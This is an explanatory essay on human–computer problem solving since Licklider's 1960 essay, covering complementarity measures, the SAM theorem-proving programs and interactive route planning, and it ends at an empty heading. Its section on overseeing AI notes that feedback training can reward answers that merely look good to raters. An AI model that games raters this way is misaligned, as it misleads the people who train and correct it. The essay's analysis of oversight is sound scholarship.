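# People and computers solving problems together: the evidence since 1960 and what it means for overseeing AI

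## What it means for a person and a machine to do better together

In human–computer problem solving, a person and a computer work on the same problem, each doing the part that suits them. The idea took its modern form around 1960, when most users still handed a finished program to an operator and came back later for the printout. Researchers have since tried it on mathematical proofs, delivery routes, chess, protein folding, medical diagnosis and, in the last few years, checking what AI systems write. Nearly all of this work rests on the claim that the two together can do what neither does well alone, but studies differ a good deal in what they compare the pair with. For example, a doctor using a diagnostic program may do better than the same doctor without it and still do worse than the program alone.

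### Licklider's partnership

The usual starting point is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), an essay by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He took the title from biology, using the example of the fig tree. Only one insect pollinates the tree, and that insect's larva lives in the tree's ovary, so each depends on the other. Licklider hoped people and computers would become as closely coupled, but said that no example existed yet. The computers he knew solved problems that somebody had already formulated in full. If a case came up that the programmer had not foreseen, the run halted until someone extended the program. He wanted the machine to help earlier, while a person was still working out what the problem was, and to keep up with the person's thinking. Speed mattered because a military commander who spent a day with a programmer and got results the next week would get them after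 the battle was over.

His evidence came from trying to record, in the spring and summer of 1957, what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures to one scale, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he chose what to attempt largely by how much clerical work it would take.

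Licklider's sample was one person, and he himself called it inadequate. Taken at face value, it gives a rough limit on how much a machine could speed up the work. If the machine did all of the preparation instantly, the person would need only the remaining 15 per cent of the time, and could get through six or seven times as many problems in the same hours. This gives no reason to think that the person's answers would be better than a machine's.

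From this he proposed a division of labour. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge what the machine produced. They would also handle the rare situations for which nobody had written a program. The machine would turn a hypothesis into a model, test the model against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do other routine work between decisions. Licklider also expected it to do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a secondary role.

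Licklider distinguished this from the large control systems of the 1950s, in which people and computers also worked side by side. The designers of those systems had aimed at full automation and fallen short, so the operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. Licklider called such systems "semi-automatic" and remarked that the people in them were there more to help than to be helped. The distinction is still useful because an observer who sees only a person at a screen cannot tell whether she is there because the results are better with her or because nobody has yet managed to automate her part.

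Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students, with similar mistakes, and Licklider thought it sensible to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. But he predicted a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

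*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the interim in which a person and a machine together do better than either alone. In the model, a person with some information of her own treats a machine's advice as independent evidence even when both draw on the same sources, so she counts the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is small, the assisted person does best at first, and the machine alone does best once it has improved enough. When the overlap is moderate, a weak machine makes the person do worse, a better one makes the pair the best choice for a while, and a still better one does best alone. When the overlap is large, the pair is never the best choice, which passes directly from the person alone to the machine alone. The result that the machine eventually does best alone depends on the assumption that people do not get better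 at using it, and Amin and colleagues note that human learning could delay that point.

### Three meanings of "too hard for a machine"

People can mean different things when they call a problem intractable for machines alone, and the value of a person's help depends on which they mean.

Some problems have too many possible solutions for a computer to check them all. A van that starts at one of 20 addresses, visits the others and returns has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need nearly two years. One more address multiplies the number by 20. Good algorithms skip almost all of these routes and solve a case of this size easily, but nobody has found one that stays fast on every large case. A person looking at the map cannot rule out any route with certainty, but she may see a good one early, or see which part of the map the computer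 should spend its time on. She is then acting as a heuristic, a procedure that usually finds a good solution without guaranteeing the best one, and she helps the computer reach a good answer sooner. An exact search can also use her route to discard every partial route that is already longer. The computer must still prove that no shorter route exists, and in the worst cases this becomes impractical as addresses are added. A faster computer or a better heuristic can remove the advantage she provides.

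In other problems, nobody has fully said what would count as a solution. Licklider quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré as saying, "The question is, 'What is the question?'" Suppose a hospital wants a fair rota of night shifts. A program can minimise any number its users give it, but the staff have never written down what fairness is, though they recognise an unfair rota when they see one. The person then supplies part of the problem, so it is hard to say what the machine would have achieved alone. Studies that compare scores tend to leave such work out. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and noted that requiring a score for the person, the machine and the pair excludes tasks that the person or the machine cannot do alone.

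A machine can also answer every question, mostly correctly, but give wrong answers that look just like the right ones. These errors can occur even when the question is clear, and more computing time will not necessarily remove them. A person can help by noticing the errors, but she may also change right answers to wrong ones. She improves the results only if the errors she fixes outweigh those she introduces.

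### Two baselines

Measuring that balance requires two baselines, the person alone and the machine alone, each at its best on the same problems. Three people who vote usually do better than one, so comparing one unaided person with a panel that had a machine's help is not a fair test of that help. The comparison is also unfair if the program working alone runs on old hardware or under a tight time limit.

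Complementarity means that the pair does better than the better of the two baselines. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of error, where L stands for the average loss on a set of cases:

L(pair) < min{L(person), L(machine)}

Augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone, which is a weaker requirement than complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same distinction but call complementarity "synergy". Their main result depended on the baseline, because the average pair did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the person or the machine did better alone.

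Evidence that a team does better than the person alone (augmentation) is easily mistaken for evidence that it does better than either the person or the machine alone (complementarity). Licklider forecast only augmentation when he wrote that the partnership would perform intellectual operations much more effectively than "man alone", though he hoped for more. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments in which an AI system's explanations had made teams more accurate. In all of them, the system alone was more accurate than either the person or the best team, so leaving the person out would have produced a larger gain. Augmentation still matters where law, ethics or safety keeps a decision in human hands, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, because the relevant baseline is then the unaided person.

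### One hundred questions

An invented example shows how the quantities fit together. A person and a machine answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions separately, with these results:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Person wrong | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The machine alone scores 70 and the person alone 60. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) name the two cases in which only one party is right. The opportunity is the share of items on which only the person is right, here 12 per cent. The risk is the share on which only the machine is right, here 22 per cent. An oracle, an imagined chooser that picks the right answer whenever either party has it, would score 48 + 22 + 12 = 82. Its score equals the machine's plus the opportunity, and also the person's plus the risk,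 so its gain over the better party is always the smaller of opportunity and risk. In this example, no way of choosing between their answers can add more than 12 points to the machine's score.

A real pair has no oracle to tell it who is right in each of its 34 disagreements. If it tosses a coin each time, it will settle 17 correctly on average and score 65. That is five points better than the person, which is enough for augmentation, but five points worse than the machine. To beat the machine, the pair must score more than 70, which means settling more than 22 of the 34 disagreements correctly, or about 65 per cent. A pair that settles 20 correctly does better than chance but would score higher still by always using the machine's answer.

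We can also calculate the pair's score by starting from the machine's 70, adding a point each time the person rightly overrules the machine and subtracting one each time she wrongly does so. If she catches 8 of the machine's 12 correctable errors but overturns 10 of its 22 good answers, the pair scores 68. If she catches 9 and overturns 5, it scores 74.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general version for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the pair keeps any answer on which both parties agree. It then beats both the person alone and the machine alone exactly when decisions that side with the person against the machine are right more often than wrong, and so are decisions that side with the machine against the person. If the machine is the more accurate party, only the person's record of overruling it needs checking. The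 result is mostly arithmetic and gives no method for overruling well, but experimenters can use it to decide what to count. Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven medical data sets. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on scans, first alone and then with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their final score was 77 per cent, against 76 per cent unaided and 80 per cent for the AI. The pair beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in three of the seven sets, and in those three the clinicians were right more often than not when they overruled the machine. Five of the seven sets used simulated advice, so the figures illustrate the condition better than they predict how a working product would perform.

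The opportunity depends on how much the errors overlap, as well as on the two accuracies. If the errors in the invented example were independent, the person would be right on 60 per cent of the machine's 30 errors, which is 18 items, and both would be wrong on 12. In the table both are wrong on 18. The six extra shared errors reduce the opportunity from 18 to 12 and the risk from 28 to 22. With the same scores of 60 and 70, the oracle could score as low as 70, if the person missed everything the machine missed, or as high as 100, if they never erred on the same item.

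A machine that errs in different places from its user can be a better partner than a more accurate one that errs in the same places. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) proves a general form of this, with strict conditions on how the errors must be related. Current models did not meet those conditions on a range of forecasting benchmarks, and prompts meant to make a model's errors less like people's had little effect. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that scientists and AI may make the same errors because they rely on the same literature and data. Anyone who expects complementarity should therefore be able to name its source. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reviews earlier work and lists some possible sources, including different information, different objectives and the ability to give kinds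 of answer that the other party cannot.

The oracle shows the most a pair can gain by choosing between two finished answers, but people who work with a machine often do more than choose. Ferrario and colleagues point out that an exchange of information can lead to an answer that neither party proposed. In the example, this is the only way the pair can correct any of the 18 items on which both are wrong. Because the questions are yes-or-no, the person and the machine give the same wrong answer on each of those items, so no disagreement prompts them to look again. Ferrario and colleagues add that complementarity can be measured only afterwards, on cases whose answers are known. It is also a relative measure, so two poor judges can achieve it by being slightly less poor together. A good average can hide a group of cases on which the pair does worse, and the score leaves out the time and effort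 that the gain took.

### Why the same question arises in overseeing AI

In AI safety, oversight means judging what an AI system does in order to train, test, correct or stop it, and it currently depends on human judgement. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. If they rate wrongly, the training rewards answers that merely look good. This was manageable when answers were short and easy to check, but AI systems now produce longer and more complex work, which raters increasingly cannot judge unaided. Scalable oversight is the attempt to help them judge it by using AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the name amplified oversight, because "scalable" can also mean covering a very large number of outputs. It is hard to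 check whether such help works because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes, the tasks that need it are by definition ones that people struggle to evaluate. A rater working with an AI assistant should therefore be compared both with the rater alone and with the assistant alone. If she only repeats the assistant's verdict, she adds nothing and its errors enter the training signal. She can add something if she is right where the machine is wrong, as panels of unaided raters were on 12.7 per cent of the items that Shi and colleagues tested, and if whoever combines the two judgements can tell when to use hers.

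## Proving theorems at a terminal: the SAM programs, 1963 to 1968

Mathematical proof was one of the first areas where researchers tried a division of labour like Licklider's. A theorem-proving program starts from axioms, which are statements assumed without proof, and uses rules of logic to derive further statements from them. Most people who wrote such programs around 1960 wanted them to run without human help, but the Applied Logic Corporation of Princeton, New Jersey, built programs for a mathematician to work with. It called the approach semi-automated mathematics and the programs SAM I to SAM VI. The Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the work through an Air Force contract.

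In *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics*, Bennett, Easton and colleagues (1967) described the aim as results "which neither component could achieve alone", meaning the person or the machine. They made this claim of complementarity long before anyone had a test for it. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, call SAM perhaps the earliest sustained research programme in their field.

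Proving theorems is a good test of how well people and computers solve problems together. Each step either follows from earlier ones or does not, so a program that checks the steps will catch mistakes that look plausible. The search is hard because even three axioms have infinitely many consequences, nearly all of them useless, and the person and computer have to find the ones that lead to the theorem.

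### From checking steps to supplying them

In the first two programs, the user did the thinking. SAM I handled the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the user worked with it to find the shortest possible proof. SAM II handled simple systems of axioms, enough for elementary geometry and set theory. The user had to work out the whole proof, while the program checked that each step was valid and drew consequences by the basic rules.

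With SAM III, which they described in 1964, the developers began to move some of the proving into the machine. Mathematicians writing for colleagues leave out small steps that their readers can fill in, but SAM II could not fill in any. SAM III had a routine called AUTO-LOGIC, which let the user state an intermediate claim and have the machine try to fill in the steps. SAM IV improved the routine and ran on a larger computer. SAM V ran on a PDP-6, a large machine whose time-sharing system let several people use it at once and get quick responses. The program also displayed the proof on a cathode-ray tube, the "CRT" of the report's title.

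By 1966 the machine's share of the work had grown more than the developers expected. At the start of that year they thought they would soon need an elaborate language in which user and program could exchange whole proofs. But AUTO-LOGIC was strong enough that the mathematician instead worked directly with its output, watching the formulas it generated and stepping in when the run went astray. Harrison and colleagues describe a range of interactive provers, from programs that only check a detailed proof to powerful ones that take some human guidance. SAM moved most of the way from the first kind to the second in a few years.

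### How AUTO-LOGIC worked

AUTO-LOGIC needed every statement in a standard form, a list of alternatives of which at least one must be true. The form has no "for all" or "there exists". Where a statement claims that something exists, the standard form gives that thing a name. For example, two sets are equal if they have the same members, so if U and V differ, some object belongs to one and not to the other. Call that object F(U, V). The statement then becomes two lists:

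- F(U, V) is not in U, or F(U, V) is not in V, or U = V
- F(U, V) is in U, or F(U, V) is in V, or U = V

Together they say that F(U, V) belongs to exactly one of the two sets unless the sets are equal.

The program then applied four processes to its formulas. Reduction used one formula to simplify another. Given the equation a = b, the program replaced a with b wherever a occurred, provided b was simpler according to a fixed ranking of all expressions. Reduction also deleted anything obviously true, such as a list that contained b = b.

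Expansion combines two formulas to make a new one. The program has to find values for the variables that make part of one formula identical to part of the other, which Bennett and colleagues call matching. For example, if a is a fixed object and x, y and z are variables, then Q(a, x) and Q(y, H(y, z)) both become Q(a, H(a, z)) when y is a and x is H(a, z).

Digression applies an equation in reverse, replacing a simple expression with a longer one. The program keeps the result only if some other formula can then simplify it. In the last process, contradiction, the program assumes a formula is false and looks for a contradiction within a short time limit. If it finds one, it deletes the formula because it follows too easily to be worth storing.

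A run on group theory shows the first three at work. A group is a set with a multiplication, and SAM V began with three axioms about it. Brackets make no difference, every x has an inverse x⁻¹ that gives the identity e when it multiplies x from the left, and e leaves everything unchanged when it multiplies from the left. The axioms do not say that the inverse also works from the right. SAM V derived that in seven steps:

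| Line | Formula | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (xy)z = x(yz) | axiom |
| 2 | x⁻¹x = e | axiom |
| 3 | ex = x | axiom |
| 4 | (x⁻¹x)y = y | digression: line 2 backwards in line 3 |
| 5 | x⁻¹(xy) = y | reduction of 4 by 1 |
| 6 | (x⁻¹)⁻¹e = x | expansion of 5 with 2 |
| 7 | ((x⁻¹)⁻¹)⁻¹x = e | expansion of 5 with 6 |
| 8 | (((x⁻¹)⁻¹)⁻¹)⁻¹e = x | expansion of 5 with 7 |
| 9 | (x⁻¹)⁻¹ = x | reduction of 8 by 6 |
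| 10 | xx⁻¹ = e | expansion of 2 with 9 |

Line 4 replaces the single symbol e with a longer expression, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. The program kept line 4 only because the first axiom could simplify it to line 5, which the rest of the proof depends on.

The program kept its formulas on two lists, one for formulas in use and one for new formulas in order of likely usefulness. AUTO-LOGIC took the most promising new formula, simplified it with the formulas in use, and then used the result to simplify them. It then combined the simplified formula with each formula in use and put the results on the second list. A user could let this run without a theorem in mind and see what it derived. To prove a specific theorem, the user entered its negation along with the axioms, and if the program reached a contradiction, the theorem was proved.

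### What the mathematician could see and do

The user first influenced the run by choosing and ordering the starting formulas. If there were too many, or the wrong ones, AUTO-LOGIC proved trivial results and never reached anything interesting. During the run, the program updated a list of formulas on a screen every second, and the user could watch it add new formulas, simplify them, and replace them with more powerful ones.

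She controlled the run with a light pen, a stylus that registers where it points on the screen. She could use it to press on-screen buttons that halted the program, deleted an unhelpful formula, or marked the place for a new one, which she then typed. She could also point to any formula to see only the steps that had led to it. She could change the time limits on matching, normally two seconds for each pair of formulas, and raising them made the program attempt longer and harder matches.

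Most of this is the first kind of help from section 1, in which a person narrows a search too large for the machine. SAM's best-known result also depended on another kind.

### SAM's lemma

The result concerns lattices. In a lattice, any two elements a and b have a meet, written a ∧ b, and a join, written a ∨ b. For example, a point on a plane, every straight line through it, and the whole plane together form a lattice. The meet of two elements is what they have in common, and their join is the smallest element that contains both. Two different lines therefore have the point as their meet and the plane as their join. The smallest element, here the point, is called 0, and the largest, here the plane, is called 1.

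A complement of a is an element c for which a ∧ c = 0 and a ∨ c = 1. In the example any line is a complement of any other, so each line has infinitely many. The example is also a modular lattice, which means that it obeys the following rule:

p ∧ (q ∨ t) = (p ∧ q) ∨ t, whenever t lies inside p

In 1965 the mathematician Robert Bumcrot published an open question about modular lattices. Suppose that a and b have exactly one complement each, and that a ∨ b and a ∧ b have at least one each. Must a ∨ b and a ∧ b then have only one each as well? Bumcrot had already shown that a and b have complements whenever a ∨ b and a ∧ b do. If r is any complement of a ∨ b, and s any complement of a ∧ b, the construction is this:

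- x = r ∨ (s ∧ b) is a complement of a
- y = r ∨ (s ∧ a) is a complement of b

SAM's lemma is that x ∧ y = r. A mirror-image version, with meets and joins exchanged, recovers s in the same way.

The answer to Bumcrot's question follows almost immediately from the lemma. If a and b each have only one complement, then x and y must be those complements, whatever r and s are. Since r = x ∧ y, there is only one possible r, so a ∨ b has only one complement. The same argument with ∧ and ∨ swapped shows that a ∧ b also has only one complement.

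With hindsight, the lemma has a short proof. Since r lies inside y, the modular rule gives x ∧ y = r ∨ (y ∧ s ∧ b). Since s ∧ b lies inside a ∨ b, we can replace y in the bracket with y ∧ (a ∨ b). This equals s ∧ a, by the modular rule and the fact that r ∧ (a ∨ b) = 0. The bracket is therefore s ∧ a ∧ b, which is 0, so x ∧ y = r.

According to Bennett and colleagues, the mathematician was developing the theory of modular lattices with SAM V, hoping to guide the program to proofs of the results Bumcrot had already published and perhaps to attack the open question later. Well before the theory seemed far enough along for that, AUTO-LOGIC derived a crude form of the lemma, and the mathematician noticed the formula and saw that it settled the question. SAM V had no way to connect the formula to the question, and the mathematician had already spent "a reasonable amount of prior effort" on the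 problem without seeing the key steps.

Bennett and colleagues credit the theorem to "Oglesby, SAM V"; Francis Oglesby was a member of the team. "Semi-Automated Mathematics" (Guard, Oglesby and colleagues, 1969), the team's paper in the *Journal of the ACM*, presents the solution of the open problem as SAM V's most notable success. Harrison and colleagues describe the lemma as the unproven conjecture, which understates what the program did. The open problem was Bumcrot's question, and the program produced the lemma as an intermediate statement before anyone had asked for it.

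### How far the evidence goes

The claim that neither could have done it alone is hard to judge from one episode. The evidence that a person needed the computer is that one mathematician had tried for a while. Bumcrot's question had been in print for about a year, and a specialist might well have found so short a proof without a computer. Bennett and colleagues do not report running AUTO-LOGIC unguided on the same axioms, so the program might have produced the formula without help. They also do not say how long the work took or how many formulas the mathematician had to read before the useful one appeared.

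The team's printed proofs do not fill these gaps or show how much the original steering mattered, because they come from later runs, when the team knew the answer and could guide the program more directly. In one run the team held back the associative laws, which say that brackets make no difference, so that the program would work on the other axioms first. A later version of SAM V had those laws built into its matching routine and gave a much shorter proof.

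The user was not typical either. Bennett and colleagues say the mathematician had "an intimate knowledge of the innards of SAM". Someone who knew lattices but not the program might have started it badly, or failed to see that it was stuck.

The episode shows that a machine can generate a useful statement that a person working on the problem has missed, and that the person can then recognise its value. The person's recognition mattered because SAM V was not searching for an answer to Bumcrot's question. Without a person, the program could have produced the same formula and left it on the list with the others.

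### Where SAM got stuck

The failures of the next two years reveal more about what the person contributed. *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics* (Bennett, Guard and colleagues, 1968), a second final report under the same title, describes what happened when the team moved on to mathematics that physicists and engineers use. SAM could generate the interesting consequences of the group axioms in a few minutes. Fields, which are number systems with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, took 20 axioms, and the team's first description of vector spaces took 36. Most of the additional conditions only recorded whether a variable stood for a vector or a number. The program combined these conditions and was swamped by trivial results. Neither better algorithms nor a magnetic drum that could store a million words solved the problem.

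In January 1967 the team changed the description instead. Roger Haydock, a team member, found that a single function could replace most of the conditions. He wrote A(J, K, W) for the result of applying the operation J to the vector K to get a vector in the space W. A symbol's position then showed what kind of thing it was. The new version needed 17 axioms, nearly all of them equations, which AUTO-LOGIC handled well, and interesting results appeared almost immediately. The new axioms were long and not at all intuitive, so a mathematician writing for other people would have had little reason to choose them. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it isolates the person's contribution better than the lemma does, because the earlier description had kept failing while the program and the machine improved.

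SAM VI, the last of the series, gave its user more of this control. The team had found that no single procedure worked best in every theory, so it added options and let the user choose the settings. Digression could now take several steps in a row, up to a maximum set by the user. The user could also rewrite the formula that decided which results the program looked at first, and change it from one stage of an investigation to the next. The team put about 30 of the most important settings in one file. Many of these controls had been usable only by people who knew SAM's inner workings, so the team wrote a simple command language to open them to people who did not program. By this stage the machine supplied nearly all the individual steps, and much of the user's work was describing the problem and tuning the search.

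From July 1967 the team also tried SAM on the design of logic circuits. The user gave the program a circuit as a set of logical formulas, with a weighting that favoured the kind of circuit she wanted, and the program looked for an equivalent with a lower weight. In one experiment it correctly redesigned an adder, which adds three binary digits, using only "not" and two kinds of "not-and" element. Bennett and colleagues thought this problem was not particularly easy to solve by hand. SAM generally did well at simplifying circuits. It had mixed results when rebuilding them from a prescribed set of parts, and did less well on harder cases than the adder. The team did not compare SAM's circuits with an engineer's, so this work provides little evidence about either baseline.

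### The lemma without a mathematician

Twenty years after the original proof, SAM's lemma had become a test problem for programs that ran without human help. A file from Argonne National Laboratory (1986) sets out the axioms and the negation of the lemma for a machine to refute. Netlib (1988), a public library of mathematical software, distributed the problem with a record of its history. Ewing Lusk's version carries the note "verified for ITP", dated 15 July 1986. This presumably means that ITP, one of Argonne's provers, had proved the lemma, though the record doesn't include a run time.

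The earliest timed run in these files is from a May 1988 version of OTTER, a later Argonne program, which proved the lemma in 223.49 seconds. It generated 20,182 formulas, kept 300, and discarded the rest as repeats or special cases of formulas it already had. The proof reaches a contradiction after 19 intermediate formulas.

ITP may not have been the first program to do it. *Lattice theory axioms*, an entry in TPTP, a standard collection of test problems for provers, credits its axioms to a 1976 paper on experiments with theorem-proving programs. Researchers were therefore giving machines lattice problems at least ten years before the Argonne file, though the entry does not mention SAM's lemma. On this record, any advantage the pair had in proving the lemma had gone within about twenty years, and possibly sooner.

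The later runs had an easier task than the pair had in 1966. Argonne's researchers already knew that the lemma was true and worth proving. They chose the 18 formulas that stated the axioms, wrote 13 more to describe the situation and deny the conclusion, and picked the rule of inference. OTTER then had to find the proof. In 1966 there was no lemma to enter, and somebody had to notice that one of the formulas on the screen answered a question in a journal. The Argonne runs show that the mathematician was no longer needed to prove the lemma, but they do not test whether a program could have picked it out.

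Few such discoveries followed SAM. Some seventy years after the first theorem-proving programs, Avigad, in *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics*, still judged that automated reasoning had contributed to very few mathematical discoveries, even minor ones. Interactive proving developed mainly in another direction. Harrison and colleagues trace one tradition that continues in today's proof assistants to Automath, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, which the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn developed in 1967 and 1968. Its user has to supply most of the argument, much as the user of SAM II did. When Avigad asked colleagues who had translated mathematics into proof assistants how they worked, most of those he considered the best used very little automation, apparently because they still had to write some steps by hand and so learned to write them all.

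## Planning routes with a person at the screen, 1968 to 2002

SAM's lemma was one success, and nobody can measure how much the mathematician and the program each contributed to it. Route planning is easier to measure, because every route has a length and researchers can sometimes prove how short the best one is. If a person and a computer find a route of 22,193 units and the shortest possible route is 22,141, theirs is about a quarter of 1 per cent too long.

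### The travelling salesman problem

The usual test is the travelling salesman problem, and the van with 20 addresses in the opening section was an example. A salesman must find the shortest tour that starts at home, visits every city on a list once and returns. With n cities there are (n − 1)! tours, that is (n − 1) × (n − 2) × … × 1, counting each direction separately. At a million tours a second, a computer would need 0.12 milliseconds to measure every tour of six cities, just over 24 hours for 15 cities and 8.3 × 10¹⁹ centuries for 33, according to the Dutch society for statistics and operations research (VVSOR, 2020).

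Programs of around 1970 did not measure every tour, but they still struggled with large problems. In *An Effective Heuristic Algorithm for the Traveling-Salesman Problem* (1973), Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan of Bell Telephone Laboratories reported that exact methods guaranteed the shortest tour but often took far too long, and that the largest problem in a leading recent study had 64 cities. Heuristics were faster, they wrote, but became slower and less reliable as problems grew, and few researchers had tried them on more than about 60 cities.

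People have an advantage when the cities are points on a flat map, because they can see some mistakes at a glance. One such mistake is a crossing, which a shortest tour never has. Suppose the link from A to B crosses the link from C to D. The two links are then the diagonals of a quadrilateral with the four cities as its corners. The diagonals are together longer than either pair of opposite sides, so the salesman can shorten the tour by replacing the crossed links with whichever pair keeps the tour in one piece.

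In 1968 the British AI researcher Donald Michie, with J. G. Fleming and J. V. Oldfield, compared a heuristic program, an interactive system and unaided people on a shortest-route problem. The study therefore tested people and computers separately as well as together. In 1971 another group published a method for larger problems. The lengths of some of its tours survive and can be compared with optimal lengths that others have since proved.

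### Letting the person finish the tour

In *A Man-Machine Approach Toward Solving the Traveling Salesman Problem*, Krolak, Felts and Marble (1971) worked on problems with 100 to 200 cities. They thought many heuristics of the time made the computer use brute force. Their computer instead organised the data "so that the human can solve the problem easily".

An annotated bibliography at the University of Waterloo lists the parts of the method. One is an easier version of the task, called the assignment problem. The computer picks a next stop for every city, so that each city comes after exactly one other and the total distance is as small as possible. Nothing forces these choices to form one tour, so the result is usually a set of separate loops, many of them just two neighbours. Computers can solve this version quickly, and on a map the loops suggest which cities belong together. The method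 also used tours that people had drawn, and three ways of improving a tour:

- Node insertion puts a city between two neighbouring stops, at the point where it adds least distance.
- A routine called 2-opt removes two links, reconnects the pieces the other way round and keeps the new tour if it is shorter. This gets rid of crossings, among other faults.
- In regional improvement, the person picks out a part of the tour that looks longer than it need be. The computer optimises that part and joins it back to the rest.

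A person can help by pointing at a region, because the computer then has far fewer orders to check. A 100-city problem has 99! tours, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁵. If the person points at a stretch of ten stops and the computer keeps the first and last fixed, the eight stops between them have only 40,320 possible orders. A computer that measured a million orders a second would finish in 0.04 seconds.

A bad suggestion also does little harm, because the computer can measure the old and new tours and keep the shorter. In most joint work nobody knows which party is right, and the oracle of the opening section is imaginary, but here adding up the distances shows which tour is better. If the pair always keeps the shorter tour, the person's advice can waste time but can't make the result worse, so a fair comparison has to give the machine alone as much time as the pair had.

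Krolak, Felts and Nelson (1972), in *A Man-Machine Approach Toward Solving the Generalized Truck-Dispatching Problem*, extended the approach to fleets, where a dispatcher has to divide the customers among several trucks as well as put each truck's stops in order. The paper reported more accurate results than earlier heuristics, and suggested using the technique for other routing, scheduling and network problems. The comparison was with other researchers' programs running alone, so it doesn't show how well a dispatcher would have done without the computer.

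### The same cities without a person

The journal received Lin and Kernighan's paper in October 1971, the same year Krolak, Felts and Marble published theirs. Lin and Kernighan's heuristic needed nobody at the screen. On Krolak's five 100-city problems, it found tours of the same length as theirs on two and shorter tours on three, using substantially less computer time.

It is now possible to say how good all these tours were. TSPLIB, a standard collection of test problems, has five 100-city problems named kroA100 to kroE100. The names suggest Krolak, and the shortest possible tours that Reinelt, in *TSPLIB95*, lists for the third and fifth have exactly the lengths that Lin and Kernighan found for Krolak's problems 26 and 28. They are almost certainly the same problems in the same order. These are the three on which the tours differed:

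| Problem | Person and computer | Lin and Kernighan's program | Shortest possible | Excess of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kroB100 (Krolak's 25) | 22,193 | 22,148 | 22,141 | 0.23% |
| kroC100 (Krolak's 26) | 20,852 | 20,749 | 20,749 | 0.50% |
| kroE100 (Krolak's 28) | 22,115 | 22,068 | 22,068 | 0.21% |

The pair's tours were very good, and a difference of half of 1 per cent would hardly matter to a real salesman. But the program did better without using a person's time, which Lin and Kernighan considered the main cost of the interactive method. Any lead the pair had over the best program when Krolak, Felts and Marble published was gone by October. A person helping the new program could have shortened these three tours by only seven units in total.

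Lin and Kernighan's program starts from a random tour and exchanges links. Earlier programs had exchanged a fixed number at a time, usually two or three, but this one works out how many to exchange as it goes. Suppose it removes a link of length 10 between A and B, and joins B to a nearby city C with a link of 4. C now has three links, so the program removes one of the old ones, a link of length 7 to D. Closing the tour by joining D to A with a link of 12 would save 10 − 4 + 7 − 12 = 1. The program records this saving and continues. It joins D to E with a link of 3 and removes one of E's old links, a link of length 6 to F. Closing the tour by joining F to A with a link of 8 would save 10 − 4 + 7 − 3 + 6 − 8 = 8. When the program can find no better way to continue, it makes the exchange that saved most and begins again from the new tour.

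To avoid long useless searches, the program abandons a chain if the gains so far no longer add up to more than zero. An exchange abandoned from one starting city can still be found from another, because the links in an exchange form a closed chain and the program can start at any city on it. If the gains are 2, −3 and 4, the running totals from the first are 2, −1 and 3, and the program gives up at the second step. If it starts from the last gain, the totals are 4, 6 and 3. Lin and Kernighan proved that whenever the total saving is positive, some starting point keeps every running total positive.

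Different random starts can end in different tours. With 100 cities, a single run typically had a 20 to 30 per cent chance of finding the best one. At 30 per cent, ten independent runs would all miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. Repeated runs still do not prove that a tour is the shortest. Lin and Kernighan took 22,148 to be the length of the shortest tour for Krolak's problem 25, but if they rounded distances as TSPLIB does, that figure was seven units too long.

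The program also chose where to search. Two good tours of the same cities usually share about 85 per cent of their links. Once the program had found between two and five good tours, it largely stopped trying to break the links they all contained, which typically made it five times as fast. In Krolak's method, a person made a similar choice by looking at the map and picking the region worth more effort. The program compared its own tours instead, so it could choose even where there was no map, for example when the "distances" were random numbers in a table, although it found the best tour less often on those problems.

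Lin and Kernighan also compared their tours with one that a person had made alone. A laser had to drill 318 holes, in three identical groups of 105 plus three extra holes, and nearly all the cost was in moving between holes. R. Habermann had planned a route by hand, joining three obvious pieces. Lin and Kernighan's route was shorter by 0.85 inch out of about 42, or 2 per cent. Computer storage had limited their tests to 110 points, so they optimised pieces of about 100 points and joined them. The machine's route therefore also depended on someone's decision about how to divide the problem.

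### Proving that a tour is the shortest

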